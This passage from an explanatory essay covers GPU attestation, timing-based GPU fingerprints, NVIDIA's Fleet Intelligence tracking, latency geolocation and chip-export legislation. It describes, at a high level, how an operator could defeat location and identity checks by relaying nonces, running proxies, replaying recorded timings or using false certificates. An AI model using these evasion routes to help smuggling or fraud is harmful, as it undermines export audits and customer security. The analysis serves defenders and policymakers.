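The weak point is enrolment in the first week, when the hospital has only NVIDIA's certificates and the operator's word that the eight GPUs are real. The same is true whenever the operator replaces a broken card. An attacker with a false certificate can succeed at either point, but not at the checks in between. A hospital that bought its own GPUs could record each one's key before sending the GPUs to the data centre.

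Enrolment is harder for customers who rent by the hour, because they may get a different GPU each time. They would need a list of GPUs from the cloud company, which they don't trust. A public, append-only list would still help, because the company couldn't add a false GPU for one victim without leaving a lasting record.

Certificates from the GPU's owner can't replace such a list at present, because NVIDIA's GPU verifier accepts only chains that end at NVIDIA's root.

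Finally, the hospital can insist on a machine in trusted premises. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the large cloud companies differ in what they will sign:

- **Microsoft** provides a certificate showing that a CVM runs in Azure. But the CPU's own launch measurement there covers a layer of Microsoft's software instead of the customer's system.
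- **Google** offered no signed statement tying a TDX or SEV-SNP machine to its buildings when the essay appeared, although it was reportedly working on one. It publishes its CVM firmware as a binary file, so someone could run that file in a basement and produce evidence that looked the same.
- **OVH and OpenMetal**, two smaller hosting companies, offered no such statement either.

Trusted premises protect mainly against forged CPU evidence, and enrolment protects against false GPU certificates. A hospital worried about both needs both.

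### A GPU certificate without a vendor key

Many rented GPUs, especially consumer cards, offer no attestation. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) introduces a check for these GPUs that runs as ordinary software and needs no key from NVIDIA.

It relies on small differences in how long a GPU's many small processors, called streaming multiprocessors, take to read from memory. The time depends partly on where each one sits on the chip. The customer runs a program in which one multiprocessor at a time performs a series of reads, each depending on the result of the one before so that the GPU can't overlap them. Timing every multiprocessor against several regions of memory gives a map of delays, measured in clock cycles.

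The software reduces the map to a short summary and hashes it together with the program's code and settings. This produces a small certificate that a verifier can check without a GPU.

Alpay and Alpay tested five rented GPUs. They kept an RTX 5090, a consumer card, fully loaded for six hours and took 358 snapshots of its timing map. The timings typically varied by 0.09 cycles, or 0.025% of the average delay, and every later map had a correlation above 0.9997 with the first. They then mixed the results for all 170 multiprocessors on the RTX 5090 with those for the 188 on an RTX PRO 6000. A simple classifier assigned every multiprocessor to the right card.

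The method can also reveal the type of GPU. On some models, the delays divide the multiprocessors into two groups, each of which reaches its own half of the memory faster:

| GPU | Multiprocessors | Groups | Extra delay for the far half |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 80 | One | None |
| H200 | 132 | Two groups of 66 | 31 cycles |
| B200 | 148 | Two groups of 74 | 30 cycles (15.5 nanoseconds) |

The B200 is divided because it consists of two chips in one package. A customer who paid for a B200 but got a V100 could detect the substitution from these timings. Alpay and Alpay also timed network signals to check the B200's rough location, and placed it within 44 km of its claimed data centre.

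The perfect score in the classification test doesn't show that the method can tell one H100 from another, which enrolment requires. The two cards tested were different products, and a customer could have told them apart by counting their multiprocessors. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for telling apart cards of the same model, instead of testing this themselves. Their stability tests cover single runs of up to six hours, but the hospital would need a fingerprint that still matched after months of reboots and driver updates.

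The certificate doesn't show which firmware the GPU runs, and it doesn't keep data secret from the operator. Alpay and Alpay regard vendor attestation as the stronger method wherever a GPU supports it.

The hardware also doesn't sign their certificate. Its hashes can show that the measurements haven't changed since the software recorded them, but not that a real GPU produced them. In the bribery case, the timing test would run on the technician's program, which could return delays recorded earlier from a real H100.

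## Using GPU identity to track and locate chips

The certificate that the hospital uses to enrol a GPU also lets other people recognise that GPU. The GPU's key never changes, so anyone who sees the certificate in March and again in October can tell that it belongs to the same GPU. The US government is interested in this because it restricts exports of advanced GPUs to China and wants to know whether smuggled ones end up there.

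### Who can see the identifier

The driver requests the GPU's certificate chain before it shares any keys with the GPU, so the chain presumably crosses the PCIe link unencrypted, where the operator can read it. The operator gains little from this, because it owns the card and can look up the serial number anyway.

NVIDIA could use NRAS requests and OCSP queries to log which GPU someone checked, when, and from which IP address, even if they run their own verifier. That address isn't always the address of the GPU's server. If a hospital checks a remote GPU by sending the evidence from a computer in its own building, NVIDIA sees the hospital's address.

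The NRAS token identifies the GPU in its "ueid" claim, so anyone who receives the token can recognise the GPU. Two companies that rented the same GPU in different weeks could discover this by comparing tokens, but they wouldn't learn anything about each other's data.

### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA's tool for tracking GPUs, Fleet Intelligence, began as monitoring software. In December 2025, NVIDIA confirmed that it had built a feature that could indicate which country a GPU was in, according to *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), a Reuters report in The Star. NVIDIA presented the software as an optional service to help data centres spot overheating and failing GPUs. NVIDIA dates the tool to 2025, but Converge Digest (2026) reported its general release, free of charge, only on 13 May 2026.

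The operator installs a small open-source program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends data to NVIDIA's cloud, where the operator can view the whole fleet on a dashboard. The table groups the main items in NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale*.

| Kind of data | Examples |
|---|---|
| GPU identity | Serial number, a unique software identifier (UUID), model |
| Server identity | Host name, machine identifier, disk serial numbers |
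| Network | Public and private IP addresses, network card address |
| Software | Driver, VBIOS and operating system versions |
| Activity | Temperature, power, memory use, errors, how busy the GPU is |

The list contains no prompts or model weights. The activity data could show an auditor that a GPU is in use, but not who is using it. NVIDIA keeps the data for 365 days unless the operator changes the setting, according to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*.

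On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. NVIDIA says the purpose is to let these companies verify the identity and location of their GPUs for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

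Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that NVIDIA gave no start date, list of GPU models or penalty for refusing. NVIDIA also didn't give the total number of GPUs in use, so the share the tool covers is unknown. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers in Southeast Asia must join a monitoring programme to become official NVIDIA partners, which suggests one way NVIDIA could enforce the rule.

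### Does the tool use the fused identity?

On newer GPUs, the agent almost certainly relies on the fused DIK. It obtains measurements through NVIDIA's attestation software, and NVIDIA says the GPU signs them "using on-device certificates based on NVIDIA root of trust". NRAS then checks them, once a day or on demand. NVIDIA doesn't name the keys, but its description matches an AK certified by the DIK.

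This check works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *DEB Installation*, the check applies to servers with confidential mode off, and the agent runs on Hopper GPUs but without attestation. This may be because Hopper GPUs can't sign reports outside confidential mode, but that is a guess. An NVIDIA official told Reuters in 2025 that the company was looking at options for older generations.

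For Hopper GPUs, the tool therefore relies on serial numbers that software on the operator's server reads and reports, with no signature from the GPU. A dishonest operator could modify that software to keep reporting a GPU after selling it. Even for Blackwell, NVIDIA doesn't say whether it checks that the signed identity belongs to the GPU with the serial number listed in the inventory.

The location method is less well documented. The Reuters report describes an estimate that is based on the time delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers and is about as accurate as other internet-based location services. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) also mentions delay. But NVIDIA's launch post, user guide and list of collected data don't describe such an estimate.

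According to the user guide, the operator assigns each server to a "compute zone", such as a data centre or a country, from a menu, so the zone records the operator's claim. The public IP address offers a rough check, but the operator can route the server's traffic through a computer in another country. NVIDIA's servers could still be timing the replies, since this doesn't require the agent to collect anything. NVIDIA hasn't documented how many servers take part, exactly what they time or how large the error is.

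### Why a signature doesn't give a location

Suppose a neocloud in Singapore buys a Blackwell GPU and secretly sends it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. A server in Singapore then checks the GPU:

1. The server sends a new nonce to the neocloud.
2. The neocloud forwards the nonce to Shenzhen.
3. The GPU signs a report containing the nonce.
4. The neocloud passes the report back, and the server checks the signature and the certificate chain.

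Every check succeeds, because the right GPU signed a new report. The report lists the GPU's firmware and settings but not its location, which the GPU cannot measure. If the neocloud could add "Singapore" to the report, the GPU would only be signing a claim it cannot verify.

Timing adds a physical limit. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. The signal has to travel both ways, so:

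maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond

If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, whatever produced it is within 400 km of the server. A reply from Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds. The neocloud can't shorten that time, but it can add a delay, as Alpay and Alpay note. A slow reply could come from Shenzhen or from a congested network in Singapore.

The device that replies has to be the GPU, so the server needs to time the signed reply itself. The table shows how the neocloud could pass weaker checks.

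| What the server checks | What a pass proves | How the neocloud could pass with the GPU in Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|
| A signed report, without timing | This GPU signed it | Forward the nonce |
| A fast reply, without a signature | Some computer is nearby | Leave an ordinary computer in Singapore |
| A signed report and a separate fast reply | This GPU exists, and some computer is nearby | Do both of the above |
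| A fast reply containing a signature on a new nonce | The GPU's private key is nearby | Extract the key, or obtain a false certificate |

NVIDIA hasn't said whether it times the signed report or only ordinary network traffic. If it times only ordinary traffic, a relay could defeat the location check, much as TEE.fail used a report from a GPU in another machine.

Timing the signed report is difficult in practice because the GPU needs time to produce it. If this took 100 milliseconds and the server counted all of it as travel time, the maximum distance would grow by 10,000 km. The server can safely subtract the shortest time in which that model of GPU can sign, but every millisecond the GPU takes beyond that still adds 100 km.

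### How precise can timing be?

The result depends heavily on having reliable servers near the GPU. Alpay and Alpay first timed signals from a rented B200 in Sofia to 30 known points on the internet. The tightest limit was a circle with a radius of 3,168 km, which ruled out nine of 11 false locations, but not Reykjavik.

They then used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measurement devices, to time signals to the B200. Of the 169 devices that got a response, one recorded a physically impossible time, probably because its registered location was wrong. Measurements from the other 168 ruled out all 11 false locations and gave the 44 km result mentioned earlier. The nearest device got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which limits the distance to 79 km. With no reliable device that close to a V100, they could locate it only to within 270 km.

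These experiments timed network replies without any signature from the GPU. Alpay and Alpay argue that their map of memory delays solves this problem, because a proxy elsewhere wouldn't have the same map. That seems too optimistic, because a dishonest operator's proxy could send a recording of the map.

Timing can locate a GPU to within about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, as reported by Voltgrid News. That is close enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen, but it may not be enough to tell Singapore from Johor, just across the border in Malaysia, and it can't confirm that a GPU is in a particular building. NVIDIA plans to keep inspecting customers' sites as well.

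A smuggler can also switch the agent off. The GPU then disappears from the dashboard, so an auditor has reason to investigate but can't see where the GPU is. Fleet Intelligence is therefore better at confirming that an honest operator still has its GPUs than at finding stolen or smuggled ones.

Export checks also depend on how well NVIDIA guards its keys. As in the bribery case, the neocloud could get a false certificate that let a laptop in Singapore pose as the smuggled GPU and sign each nonce within milliseconds. NVIDIA could catch this if it compared the laptop's public key with the one it recorded when it made the GPU. A smuggler has less reason to extract the real DIK than someone who wants patient notes does, because extraction would probably ruin the GPU the smuggler is trying to sell.

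### What US legislators want

Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House of Representatives on 15 May 2025 (Reuters, 2025). As introduced, it would have required makers of AI chips to build location verification into them before export. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version that allows more ways to comply. Its text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Secretary up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Timed location signals are one option, but periodic inspections would also count.

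Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" inspections needn't be a surprise, so an operator could prepare for them. The objection is reasonable, because an operator with missing GPUs could borrow some for the day. However, an inspector who checked the borrowed GPUs' certificates against the sales records would notice.

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor who used to design chips, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him that chip tracking is feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to requests to confirm Foster's account. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns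 for the bill, reports that prototype location checks already run on H100s.

The bill is not yet law. In November 2026, it was one of three chip-security bills being considered for the annual defence bill, and Rehman expected the final text in December.

NVIDIA announced its new requirement three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee. Huang told the committee he believed people were smuggling computers containing NVIDIA's chips, but said the company had followed the export rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

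The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also raised reports that Chinese developers use advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A location check can't detect this, because the GPU is where it should be. The Commerce Department has separate rules for remote access, which NVIDIA says it is applying worldwide.

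### Kill switches and back doors

NVIDIA argues that Fleet Intelligence can help stop smuggling without giving anyone control over the GPU. In December 2025, the company said that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or back doors, and that the Fleet Intelligence agent only reads data. The service was entirely optional then, but it is no longer optional for non-US neoclouds. NVIDIA hasn't withdrawn its statements about the hardware.

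The known design is consistent with those statements. A GPU has a permanent identity, but software on the host has to request it and send it somewhere. NVIDIA can revoke a GPU's certificate, which makes the GPU fail attestation but doesn't stop it from computing. Outsiders can read the agent's source code to check what it sends.

However, they can't rule out a hidden feature in the GPU's closed firmware, and NVIDIA could add a location lock to a future version. The draft of the Chip Security Act discussed in CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* doesn't call for a mandatory kill switch and prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process. That may reassure an American customer more than a Chinese one, who has to consider that Congress could change the law.

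China's top cybersecurity regulator called NVIDIA in for questioning about possible back doors after US politicians began demanding location checks, according to the Reuters report in The Star. NVIDIA strongly denied that there were any. Software experts told Reuters that NVIDIA could add location verification without weakening its products' security.

It is unclear whether the regulator ever reached a conclusion. In January 2026, China allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy H200s, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. The approval may reflect China's need for computing power more than any finding about back doors.
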